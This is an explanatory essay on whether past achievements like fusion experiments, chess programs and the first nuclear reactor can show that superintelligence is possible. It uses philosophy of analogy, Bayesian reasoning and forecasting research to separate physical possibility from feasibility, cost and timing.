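# Whether past technical achievements can show that a new capability, such as superintelligence, is possible

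## What does it mean to say that a capability is possible?

An argument from past achievement starts with something people have already done and concludes that they, or their machines, can do something new. Such arguments appear in medicine and energy research and are common in debates about superintelligence. A superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) gave a similar early definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He left open what it would run on, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers, or even cultured brain tissue.

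Two of these arguments come up again and again. In plain form:

- Doctors have cured diseases that people once thought incurable, so researchers can do this too.
- Machines have reached human level at one task after another, so they can go further.

Human level means performance equal to that of skilled people on a stated task, such as chess, or on all cognitive tasks if the speaker says so. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), from the research project AI Impacts, calls a set of AI systems "superhuman" if together they match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. A collection of programs that equalled people at every task and substantially surpassed them only at Go and arithmetic would meet this definition, but it would not be a superintelligence.

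Both arguments run from a source case, the past achievement, to a target, the capability whose possibility the speaker wants to support. In the argument from cured diseases, "this" can refer to either of two targets. Some speakers mean that people can build a superintelligence. Others assume the machine exists and mean that it could then do some particular thing, such as cure cancer. Support for one is not support for the other, because people might build a superintelligence that fails to cure cancer, or cure cancer without one. A cured disease is evidence about what human biology allows and what medical researchers can do, but it seems to tell us little about whether people can build such a machine. A machine's victory at chess is evidence about what people can build, but it seems to tell us little about whether a machine could cure cancer. Someone who predicts both that we will build a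 superintelligence and that it will cure cancer has made two claims, and the combined prediction can be no more likely than the less likely of them.

### Five claims in one word

The meaning of "can", like that of "this", depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot or could not be so, each true for a different reason. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it, and one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. In a dialogue in the same entry, Caesar says that he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra agrees, but adds that he couldn't have, since he had promised to meet her. They don't contradict each other, because they are using "could" in different senses. Similarly, there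 may be no contradiction when a physicist says that people can build some machine, because no law of nature forbids it, and an engineer says that they can't, because they couldn't do it with any tools she knows of.

Someone who argues from past achievement and concludes that a capability is "possible" may be making any of five claims:

- It is logically consistent: the description contains no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition, consistency with the laws of logic.
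- It is physically possible: the laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone could bring it about.
- It is feasible: people could bring it about on purpose, with means they have or could obtain.
- It is affordable: somebody could do it at a price they would accept, given the alternatives.
- It is likely by a date: it will probably happen before some stated year.

Philosophers draw some of these distinctions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* separates theoretical physical possibility from technological possibility. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (Gyenis, 2025) takes up John Norton's complaint that philosophers' examples of physical possibility either reduce to logical and empirical possibility or don't make good sense. This dispute matters less here, because the arguments about machines are mostly about whether physical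 possibility, however one analyses it, is enough to establish feasibility.

People also use "possible" to describe their own evidence. "Fred cannot be the killer", another of the encyclopedia's ten sentences, is true because the facts rule him out. Similarly, someone who calls superintelligence possible may mean only that nobody has ruled it out. That is a very weak claim, and one can make it without citing the history of medicine.

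### Controlled fusion, from the stars to the electricity bill

Fusion is the merging of light atomic nuclei, which releases energy. It makes a good test because the five claims come apart so cleanly.

Logic rules out neither nuclei that merge and release energy nor a spaceship that outruns light. Only facts about nature can show which is physically possible. Fusion powers the stars, as MIT Sloan's *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026) notes, so a sustained release of energy by fusion is physically possible. But a star's own gravity squeezes its fuel, and no laboratory has as much mass as a star, so the stars don't show whether people can sustain fusion in a building.

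Past technical achievements can show, up to a point, that a new capability is possible. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers compress a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until it fuses. Wurzel and Hsu's *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) reports that a shot there on 5 December 2022 released 1.5 times as much energy as the lasers had supplied, making it the first controlled experiment to pass what they call scientific breakeven. By April 2025 the ratio had reached 4.13. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), the physicist John Holdren, a former science adviser to President Obama, instead compares the output with the electricity used. The best shot yielded 8.6 megajoules, which under optimistic assumptions would make 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth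 of what the shot consumed. He concludes that true breakeven is still unsolved after seventy years.

Wurzel and Hsu divide the fusion energy by the energy of the laser light, while Holdren divides it by the energy drawn from the grid. I think they differ over the target, not the measurements. Getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in is feasible, because people have done it. Whether fusion can run a power station remains open, and Observer's *Nuclear Fusion Energy's Long Promised Future Starts to Look Commercially Real* (2026) notes that no fusion plant is in operation anywhere. According to Holdren, the California facility manages two shots a day at best, while a practical laser reactor would need around ten a second, which is more than 400,000 times as many. The facility's fuel pellets cost around $10,000 each when he last looked, and a reactor would need them for a few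 cents.

Even if engineers close those gaps, a fusion plant might still lose money. The study that MIT Sloan describes proposes an "economic Q", the ratio of capital gained to capital spent, which has to exceed 1 for a plant to be viable. Even Dennis Whyte, who co-wrote the study and co-founded a leading fusion company, treats the economics as a separate problem from the physics. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich expect the technology's cost to fall more slowly than earlier studies had predicted. Viability also depends on competing energy sources, so the same plant could be affordable in one decade and uncompetitive in the next. According to modelling that Observer cites, fusion could grow to 100 gigawatts, about the size of the American nuclear fleet, at a capital cost of roughly $7,000 per kilowatt if market conditions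 are favourable. If other energy sources keep expanding aggressively, the cost would have to be less than half that.

People who agree that fusion powers the stars can still disagree by decades about when it will power a commercial plant. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that about 70% of fusion firms expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Holdren would bet against any successful commercial reactor before 2050. Neither source is ideal, since the firms have investors to please and Holdren says he has not followed the field particularly closely since 2017. Bostrom made the general point in discussing computers, arguing that studies of what is physically feasible show at most what will happen if people want it to, not when it will happen.

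A little probability makes plain how much the stars contribute. Let *B* be the event that someone builds a commercial fusion plant by a given year, and *F* the claim that sustained fusion is physically possible. Since nobody can build the plant unless *F* is true,

P(*B*) = P(*F*) × P(*B* given *F*).

Seeing a star, and understanding what powers it, sets P(*F*) to 1. This raises the forecast by about 11% (a factor of 1/0.9) for someone who had thought *F* 90% likely, and tenfold for someone who had thought it 10% likely. A natural example therefore changes a forecast substantially only when physical possibility was seriously in doubt, unless the example also gives engineers some idea of how to do the job. Pellets, budgets and rival power sources affect only the other factor.

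### Why physical possibility does not give feasibility

With fusion, the gap between what nature allows and what people can do may be only a matter of time. AI Impacts gives two examples in which people may never close that gap, however long they try.

Over the last ten minutes, the water at Niagara Falls has moved through one exact series of positions. That series is physically possible, since it just happened, but it may be that no one will ever be able to repeat it on purpose.

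The other example, which AI Impacts puts in a footnote, concerns hash functions. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any input, say a document, into a short string of set length. Running it forwards takes a tiny fraction of a second. Now suppose someone hands over a string that the function produced and asks for an input that yields it. Such an input certainly exists. But for a good modern hash with 256-bit outputs, no known method does much better than guessing, and there are about 10^77 possible outputs. A computer that tried a billion billion inputs every second would need something like 10^59 seconds. The universe is around 4 × 10^17 seconds old. (Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, so even this textbook case of infeasibility rests partly on a record of failed attempts.)

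AI Impacts suggests two reasons why a physically possible thing might be out of reach. First, it may be computationally hard to turn a reference to the thing into a description that somebody could act on. For example, "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" picks out one arrangement of water without giving the position of any drop. Second, people may have the description but be unable to carry it out, because it requires impossibly fine control of particles or because small errors in a chaotic flow grow until the water is doing something else. Both reasons apply to Niagara. Only the first applies to the hash puzzle, since anyone who knew the input could type it in.

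AI Impacts judges that neither difficulty appears to apply to superintelligence, so it takes the physical possibility of superhuman AI as a strong sign that it is feasible, barring some other obstacle. It offers little argument for this step. The step needs one because the description "a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks" specifies what the system would do but not how to arrange its parts, much like a request for an input that yields a given hash.

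Building superintelligence differs from these examples in two ways, which I find fairly persuasive. Recreating Niagara requires one exact arrangement, whereas a great many designs might count as superintelligent. And a wrong guess at a hash input doesn't show how close it was, while a slightly better AI system usually scores slightly better on some test, so developers can keep what works and build on it. How far that process goes is an open question. If developers reached a point where better designs produced no visible gain on any test they could run, their search would begin to resemble the hash puzzle.

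### An instance of the thing, or an instance of something else

An existence proof is an actual instance of a thing, which shows that things of that kind are physically possible. Stars are an existence proof for sustained fusion. They are actual cases of it, so the argument doesn't rely on a further premise about similarity.

An analogy starts from an example of a different capability. Fission power stations, which split heavy nuclei, have run for decades, and someone might conclude that fusion power stations will run too. The inference depends on whether the things that made fission work are also present in fusion. Some are, since both kinds of plant turn heat from nuclear reactions into electricity. But a fission chain reaction can start at room temperature, while the fuel in the fusion reactors now being designed has to be hotter than the centre of the Sun. This requirement has held fusion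 up for seventy years, and the success of fission doesn't show whether it can be met.

Whether an example counts as an existence proof or an analogy depends on how one describes the target. A star is an instance of "sustained fusion" but only an analogue of "a fusion power station". A human brain is an instance of "a physical system with human abilities" but at best an analogue of a machine that outperforms every human. A chess program is an instance of "a machine that beats the best humans at chess". One can always turn an analogy into a proof by broadening the description, but this proves a weaker claim, often one that nobody had denied.

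Neither of the two stock arguments contains an existence proof of its target. A cure for one disease is not an example of a cure for another, let alone of a superintelligence, and a machine at human level on a list of tasks is not an example of one far above human level on nearly all of them. Past achievements can still be evidence about feasibility, cost and timing. The stars prove beyond reasonable doubt that nature allows fusion, but they don't show whether people can build a fusion plant, what it would cost or when it would be running. Fission plants don't prove that fusion is possible, but people designed them, paid for them and got them running by a known year, so they are evidence on those questions if the comparison with fusion holds at all.

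## When does one achievement give reason to think another is possible?

Philosophers have studied for centuries what makes comparisons like the one between fission and fusion plants hold. Their examples come mostly from science, but much of what they found also applies to engineering. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. A source case resembles a target in some known ways and has a further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, and many hopeless arguments have this form, so the form alone can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

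### Life on other planets

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that other planets resemble the Earth. They orbit the Sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that various kinds of living creatures might inhabit them.

The philosopher Mary Hesse (1966) set out arguments like this in two columns, one for the source case and one for the target. Here is Reid's argument applied to Mars, with rows added for a difference and for something nobody knew at the time:

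| | Earth (source case) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Orbits the Sun | Orbits the Sun |
| | Has a moon | Has moons |
| | Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| | Subject to gravity | Subject to gravity |
| Negative analogy | Year of 365 days | Year of 687 days |
| Neutral analogy | Seas of liquid water | Unknown in 1785 |
| Conclusion | Supports life | May support life |

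The labels on the left come from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote a treatise on probability (1921). The positive analogy is the list of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy is whatever people know about the source case but haven't yet established for the target. The conclusion starts out in the neutral analogy, since anyone who already knew whether Mars had life wouldn't need the argument. (Reid had even less to go on than the table suggests, because nobody saw a moon of Mars until 1877.)

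Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and those within a column vertical. The Earth and Mars both have moons, which is a horizontal relation. If the Earth's moon has helped life, that is a vertical relation. Reid's argument relies almost entirely on horizontal relations. He lists what the planets have in common but doesn't say what those features have to do with life.

### Why counting similarities fails

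John Stuart Mill thought one could measure the strength of an analogy by counting the properties two things share. If they agree in nine of their ten known properties, he reasoned, the chance that they agree in the next one is 0.9. He applied this only where people knew a good deal about both things, and he dismissed Reid's argument about the planets because people knew so little about them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains two problems with counting similarities and differences. First, nobody knows how to count them. A planet's turning on its axis might be one similarity, or three if having days and having nights are separate items. Second, the items listed are not a random sample of all properties, because people look for similarities if they like the conclusion and differences if they don't.

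Some similarities give no reason to expect others. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, works logically like "has the same length as", among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that line segments of one length do too.

A similarity can count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Both places are very cold today, but three and a half billion years ago Mars was probably warmer, and so less like Antarctica. Because cold makes life harder to sustain, the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

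The two cases must have a relevant similarity, meaning a shared feature that helps to explain why the source case succeeded. Hesse's causal condition is a version of this requirement: the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature in the conclusion in the source case, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. She also ruled out any analogy whose target was known to lack something essential to the source case. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, and on her view they had to give up the analogy when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

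The causal condition seems a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Sharp metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too, and he rightly proposed a test: "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, only that they had occurred together so far, but his guess was still reasonable.

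Bartha's own theory, the articulation model, loosens Hesse's condition. It has two requirements:

- Prior association: there must be a clear connection, in the source case, between the similarities and the feature in the conclusion. The connection may be a cause, but it can also be a strong correlation or a mathematical proof.
- Potential for generalisation: there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

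One of his examples starts from the fact that, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. He asks whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The way to judge this is to examine the proof about rectangles, because the resemblance between squares and cubes doesn't settle the question.

Let a rectangle have sides *x* and *y*. A fixed perimeter fixes the sum *x* + *y*, and the area is the product *xy*. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the rectangle with the largest area is a square. Now let a box have sides *x*, *y* and *z*. A fixed surface area fixes the sum *xy* + *yz* + *zx*, and the product of those three terms is (*xyz*)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal, so the volume is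 largest when the three terms are equal, which makes the box a cube.

Here the analogy became a proof, because the reason for the first result was also a reason for the second. Engineers can rarely get a proof, but they can look for a reason that applies to both achievements.

### Worth taking seriously, or probable?

Some people who argue by analogy want to show that an idea deserves investigation, and others want to show that it is probable to some degree.

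Joseph Priestley's 1769 argument about electricity is of the former kind. There is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational pull inside a hollow shell of uniform density. Priestley suggested that electrical force might therefore weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Many other laws were compatible with what people knew at the time, and the point of the analogy was to pick out one to test, not to give it a probability. Darwin, on the other hand, wrote in a letter that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable".

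No formula converts the conclusion that an idea is worth investigating into a probability that it will work. An idea with a 2% chance of working may deserve investigation if the test is cheap or the potential benefit is very large, so a good case for a research programme may be only weak evidence that it will succeed. Bartha defends the articulation model only as a way to show that an idea is worth taking seriously. Arguments from past achievement often show this much, but people then cite them as if they had shown that the new capability was likely.

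### Norton's objection

John Norton thinks the search for a general form is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that simple schemes allow too many bad inferences, and that philosophers who add conditions to exclude them always need to add more. Bartha's model has many conditions, and its users still have to rely on judgement at crucial points.

Norton's examples of failure are instructive because the arguments were reasonable. Dark hollows on the Moon look like seas but contain no water. Astronomers saw lines on Mars that resembled canals, but there are no canals. Sound waves need air and water waves need water, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves also need a medium, which they called the ether. That argument even passes a causal test, since the medium carries the wave in both source cases. It failed because light doesn't need a medium, and no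 scheme for grading arguments would have revealed that.

On his view, an analogy is always justified by some particular fact about the subject, which he calls the fact of analogy. Galileo saw bright points on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of the sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part, as mountain tops do on Earth at dawn. He inferred that the Moon had mountains, and used the geometry of triangles to work out that the highest rose about four miles. He could have made the same argument without the Earth, by comparing the Moon to a head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the light catches the tip of the nose before the rest of the face. The argument depended on the fact that the patterns on the Moon were shadows cast by straight rays of light.

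The Reynolds analogy, from engineering, is another of Norton's cases. When hot gas flows through a cooler pipe, friction slows it down, and it also loses heat to the wall. Osborne Reynolds proposed that the same process was behind both losses. In modern notation,

*f*/8 = *St*,

where *f* measures the friction and *St*, the Stanton number, measures the rate of heat transfer. This would be very convenient if it held everywhere, because engineers can get the friction from a simple pressure reading, while heat transfer is much harder to measure. They found out where it holds by taking measurements. It is a fairly poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow. It fails for liquids in turbulent flow, and it fails for any fluid in smooth flow. Nobody got this answer by weighing up the ways in which liquids resemble gases.

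Bartha replies that Norton's account works well when people already know what the source case and the target have in common, but gives little guidance when this is in doubt, as it was for Reid. That's a fair objection, and anyone wondering about a machine that nobody has built is in Reid's position. But both accounts require much the same work, which is to find out why the source case turned out as it did and whether the reason applies to the target. Bartha's conditions help organise that work, but Norton seems to be right that they can't replace it.

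### From a broken table to an unbroken one

The arguments so far could be about any feature at all. Sonia Roca-Royes has a theory specifically about possibility: how people know that something can happen to a thing when it hasn't happened yet. In outline, Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, describes the reasoning like this:

1. Some thing *b* had feature F, and then it did G.
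2. Whatever has happened can happen, so *b* could do G.
3. So things with F can do G.
4. Another thing, *a*, has F.
5. So *a* can do G, even if it never does.

Suppose *b* is a wooden table that broke and *a* is the unbroken wooden table in her office. F is being a wooden table and G is breaking. She knows that her table can break because another one did. Only step 3 is risky, since it goes from one case to a general rule. It depends on the uniformity of nature, the assumption that things that are alike in the relevant ways can do, and undergo, the same things.

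She calls a feature F an epistemic anchor if it can support step 3. Being a wooden table is an anchor for breaking, but not for everything that has ever happened to a wooden table.

The thing must also have F before it does G. In one of her examples of the method going wrong, it is used to infer that Malala Yousafzai could have grown from the same sperm and egg as her neighbour, because both are human. Being human is not an anchor here, because nobody is human first and only later comes from a particular sperm and egg.

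The case for transparent iron fails in a different way. People can easily imagine it, and some solids are transparent, but on present evidence Roca-Royes finds no anchor that would support an inference from those solids to iron. She works through a similar case, the naturally purple cow, in more detail. Some animals are naturally purple, but they are only distantly related to cows and none are mammals, so being an animal is not an anchor for being purple. If about 80% of furred mammal species had purple members, being a furred mammal could be an anchor.

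The purple cow comes from Peter van Inwagen (1998), who is sceptical about how much people know about such remote possibilities. Peter Hawke (2011) took up his scepticism, and Amie Thomasson has the related worry that methods based on experience may cover everyday possibilities but not the ones philosophers argue about. Roca-Royes accepts that her method has limits but doesn't think they are all permanent, because new cases can supply new anchors and people can sometimes create such cases.

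If no past achievement is a good analogy for a new capability, the capability may or may not be possible. For example, the lack of a good analogy for transparent iron doesn't show that iron could never be transparent.

The stock argument about machines looks rather weak in this form. Say that *b* is a chess program, G is outperforming people, and F is being a machine. Then step 3 is the claim that machines can outperform people, at chess or at anything else. But toasters are machines too, so "machine" is about as much use here as "animal" was for the cow. A narrower F might do better, such as being a program that can practise a task millions of times and find out immediately how well it did. That could well be an anchor for other tasks that allow the same kind of practice, but winning more games of chess won't show whether it is an anchor for tasks that don't.

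### How much does one need to know already?

To choose F well, people have to know something about why *b* did G. But if they need to understand the causes before they can use the source case, it is unclear what the source case adds.

A past case is most useful to people who know which factors matter but not what those factors add up to. Someone who knows exactly what load will break any wooden table of a given thickness can work out that the office table is breakable without having heard of another table breaking. By contrast, a past case is little help to someone who knows nothing about what makes tables break, because they have no grounds for thinking that the wood matters rather than the colour.

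The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from work by Todd Davies and Stuart Russell. Suppose a used car's value to a given buyer depends on its make, year, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. The buyer can't work out what any car is worth from this rule alone. But if one car has just sold for $500 and another matches it on all six, the buyer should value the second at $500 too.

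Inventors often don't know all the relevant factors, and neither do medical researchers when they test a drug on animals. A past success is then still some evidence that another is possible, but the most important factor may be one they don't know about.

### Building the missing case

Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, suggests that people can make a comparable case when they have none to learn from. Her running example is a young horse called Joey. A buyer can conclude that Joey could clear a 1.3-metre fence, because other horses of his breed and size do it regularly. If the fence is 2.55 metres high and the buyer knows of no similar horse that has cleared anything near that height, she should stay agnostic about whether Joey could.

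Scientists often draw conclusions about what is possible without data on a similar case. Suppose they want to know whether a new virus could spread through a population in a certain way. They have no data on a similar outbreak, and they can't release the virus to see what happens. They build a model instead, and if the outbreak occurs in the model under the right constraints, they infer that it could occur in the population.

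The inference is only as strong as the similarity between the model and its target, and what counts as similar depends on the question. For example, there is a scale model of San Francisco Bay with running water. To show whether a plan to secure more fresh water could disturb the bay's ecosystem, the model has to reproduce the bay's saltiness, tides and river flows, but not its surface tension. Sjölin Wirling admits that it can be hard to tell which features matter when data and theory are scarce, which is often when people most want a model.

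A model is better than imagination at exposing gaps in an idea. Anyone can picture a purple cow without knowing any genetics, but a computer program with a missing step won't run. Prototypes and pilot plants are useful for much the same reason. As a source case, a working prototype is usually much better evidence than a famous invention from another field, because somebody built it to resemble the target in the ways that seemed to matter.

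### How far should one success move a forecast?

Some arithmetic shows how much a relevant similarity is worth. The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no study. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

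Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that Joey can clear 1.3 metres. She might then learn any of three things.

She might hear that another horse of the same breed has cleared that height. Jumping ability depends partly on breed, so the other horse's success is somewhat more likely if Joey can clear the height than if he can't. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her odds become 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%.

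Or she might find out why the other horse succeeded. Say it was the power in its hindquarters, and a vet examines Joey and finds the same power in his. If that finding is nine times as likely when Joey can jump the fence as when he can't, her odds go from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

Or the dealer might mention a horse he once sold that easily cleared 1.3 metres. The story may be true, but he has sold hundreds of horses and would have had one like that to mention whatever Joey was like. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her probability stays at 50%. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because whether we hear about a case depends on how it turned out. Selection effects are common in the history of invention.

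The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty with treating analogies in this way. Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising probabilities in response to new evidence, but an analogy often consists of facts that everybody already knew. Everyone has heard that people learned to fly, so reminding them of it gives them no new evidence, and by the theorem their probabilities shouldn't change. It is also unclear what starting probability to give an idea that nobody had thought of before. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies instead show that a new idea deserves a starting probability high enough for later evidence to make a difference.

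This difficulty is less serious for the buyer than it looks. She may have known for years that the other horse could jump, but the explanation of the jump and the vet's report on Joey were new, and together they moved her to 90%. Similarly, a new finding about why an old technology worked will probably change more minds about a future one than another mention of that old technology.

### When ten successes count as one

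Several analogies for the same conclusion make a stronger argument than one, as textbooks often advise, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose the buyer now hears that ten horses of Joey's breed have cleared 1.3 metres. For simplicity, assume that either every horse of the breed, including Joey, can clear this height with an ordinary rider, or none can. If they all can, the ten horses were certain to succeed. If none can, a horse needs a brilliant rider to clear it, and each rider has a two in three chance of being brilliant.

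If only one horse had jumped, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5, and the buyer would go from 50% to 60% confident, as before. Ten horses with ten different riders are far stronger evidence. If the breed couldn't do it, all ten riders would have to be brilliant. The chance of that is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so the likelihood ratio is about 58 and the buyer should be 98% confident that the breed can do it.

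Now suppose the same person rode all ten horses. If the breed can't do it, one brilliant rider could still explain every jump, and the chance that the rider is brilliant is still two in three. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5 again, and the buyer is 60% confident after ten successes, just as she was after one. Even a hundred successes with the same rider wouldn't make her more confident. To learn more, she would have to see a horse jump with a different rider.

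When one component becomes cheap, a dozen products that use it may appear within a few years, and together they look like a long run of successes. They are good evidence that other products that lacked only that component are possible. If a new capability also needs something else, the dozen products may be little more evidence that it is possible than the first one was.

### Four questions for any comparison

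Anyone who meets an argument from past achievement can put four questions to it.

- **What made the source case succeed?** If nobody can say, the argument rests on general resemblance, like Reid's. It may still show that the idea is worth investigating.
- **Does the target share it?** "Both are machines" is rarely enough. The shared feature should be one that helps to explain the success, and there should be some evidence that the target has it, apart from the hope that it does.
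- **What differs?** Most differences are harmless. The ones to look for would stop the cause from working in the target, or would mean that the target needs something more.
- **How was the source case chosen?** If the speaker could have found a success to mention whatever the truth about the target, the example adds nothing. If there are several examples, it is worth checking whether they all had the same rider.

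The same questions apply to arguments from past failure. Someone who argues that a machine can't be built because earlier attempts failed should be able to explain what stopped those attempts and why it would stop the next one.

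## How well has the past predicted what could be built?

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. People who think superintelligence is feasible often quote him, usually in lists of experts who called something impossible shortly before someone did it. Such lists show that eminent people can be badly wrong. Whether they show anything more depends on what Rutherford knew and what changed other physicists' minds.

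### From moonshine to a working reactor

Rutherford was arguing from past failure, and he could explain its cause. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, dozens of times the energy of the incoming proton. But nuclei repel protons because both have a positive charge, and only roughly one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. The energy of the rest was lost, so the experiment used millions of times more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about this method, which has never produced useful power.

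Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He later said that it annoyed him and that he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street in Bloomsbury. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, and the reaction would keep itself going. Chemists already knew of chain reactions among molecules, which were a loose precedent.

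Szilard had answered Rutherford's objection, but he had no evidence that any element behaved like this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and began looking for such an element. He had high hopes for beryllium, but it did not work, and other elements failed too. These failures were good reason to become less confident, and Szilard did. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it.

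That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and calculated that each split should release about 200 million electronvolts. Even a very slow neutron could set off this process, called fission.

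Fission released energy, but a chain reaction also needed spare neutrons, and nobody yet knew whether fission produced any. Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi called neutron emission a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said ten per cent. In March 1939, teams in Paris and New York found the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn, in New York, estimated that each fission produced about two. Anyone who had shared Fermi's doubts now had reason to think a chain reaction was much more likely.

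There was still a good chance that too many neutrons would be wasted. More than 99% of natural uranium is a kind that absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slowing the neutrons down with graphite helps, but impurities in the graphite absorb neutrons too. The outcome depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. One neutron becomes *k*ⁿ neutrons after *n* generations.

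In 1941 Fermi's group built a test pile of uranium oxide and graphite and calculated from it that *k* would be about 0.87, however large they made the pile. At that value, a hundred generations would reduce a million neutrons to about one. By the summer of 1942 they had purer materials and *k* had reached about 1.007, at which a hundred generations would double the number of neutrons. (German physicists were less lucky. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and got too high a figure, probably because his sample was impure, and the German project relied on heavy water instead.)

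The Chicago pile sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, at a power of about half a watt. By then this was expected, because Fermi had taken neutron counts as the layers went up and used them to predict how large the pile would have to be.

Precedent was of very little use in predicting whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. The analogy with chemical chain reactions may have helped Szilard to see what to look for, but he couldn't use it to work out whether uranium gave off enough neutrons. If fission had released only one neutron on average, the pile in Chicago would never have worked, however impressive earlier feats of engineering had been, from the steam engine to the aeroplane.

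### What the lists leave out

Lists of refuted sceptics suffer from a selection effect. Suppose experts have dismissed 200 projects as hopeless and were right about 180 of them. People retell the 20 mistakes because they make good stories. Most of the other 180 projects ran out of money and left little behind, and few people write books about a scientist who correctly said that a machine wouldn't work. Someone who reads only these stories sees experts who were wrong 20 times out of 20, when their actual error rate was 10%. A list of 20 stories would look the same if the experts had been wrong about 100 of the 200 projects.

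Retelling also changes the stories that survive. Most versions of Rutherford's remark leave out the protons, so he seems to have had no reason for it. Versions of Szilard's story that leave out the beryllium make him seem surer than he was.

A sceptic can make a list too:

| Goal | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion | In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted a way of releasing fusion energy under control within two decades | No fusion power plant was running in 2026 |
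| A computer as world chess champion | In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted it within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Machines that can do any work a person can | In 1965 Simon predicted them within twenty years | Nobody had built them by 1985 |
| People on Mars | In 1969 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed a landing in 1982 | Nobody has landed |

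This list has the same fault, since it leaves out the promises that people kept. It also mixes different kinds of failure. The chess prediction was off by about thirty years, but the goal was feasible. Von Braun never got the money for his expedition, so the fact that it never happened is weak evidence that engineers couldn't have managed it. The campaign against cancer could also go on the list, though curing "cancer" involves many separate goals.

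The two lists differ as evidence, though, because one success proves that something is feasible, while even a long run of failures can't prove that it's infeasible. This is a reason to be careful about calling something infeasible, but not a reason to expect any particular project to succeed.

### Do analogies make people better forecasters?

In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested analogies directly by asking experts to predict the decisions that people had made in eight conflicts. Some experts just gave their judgement. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then worked out a forecast from this second group's answers.

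Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who didn't use the procedure and about 28% for random guessing. The figure was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting the experts collaborate didn't help.

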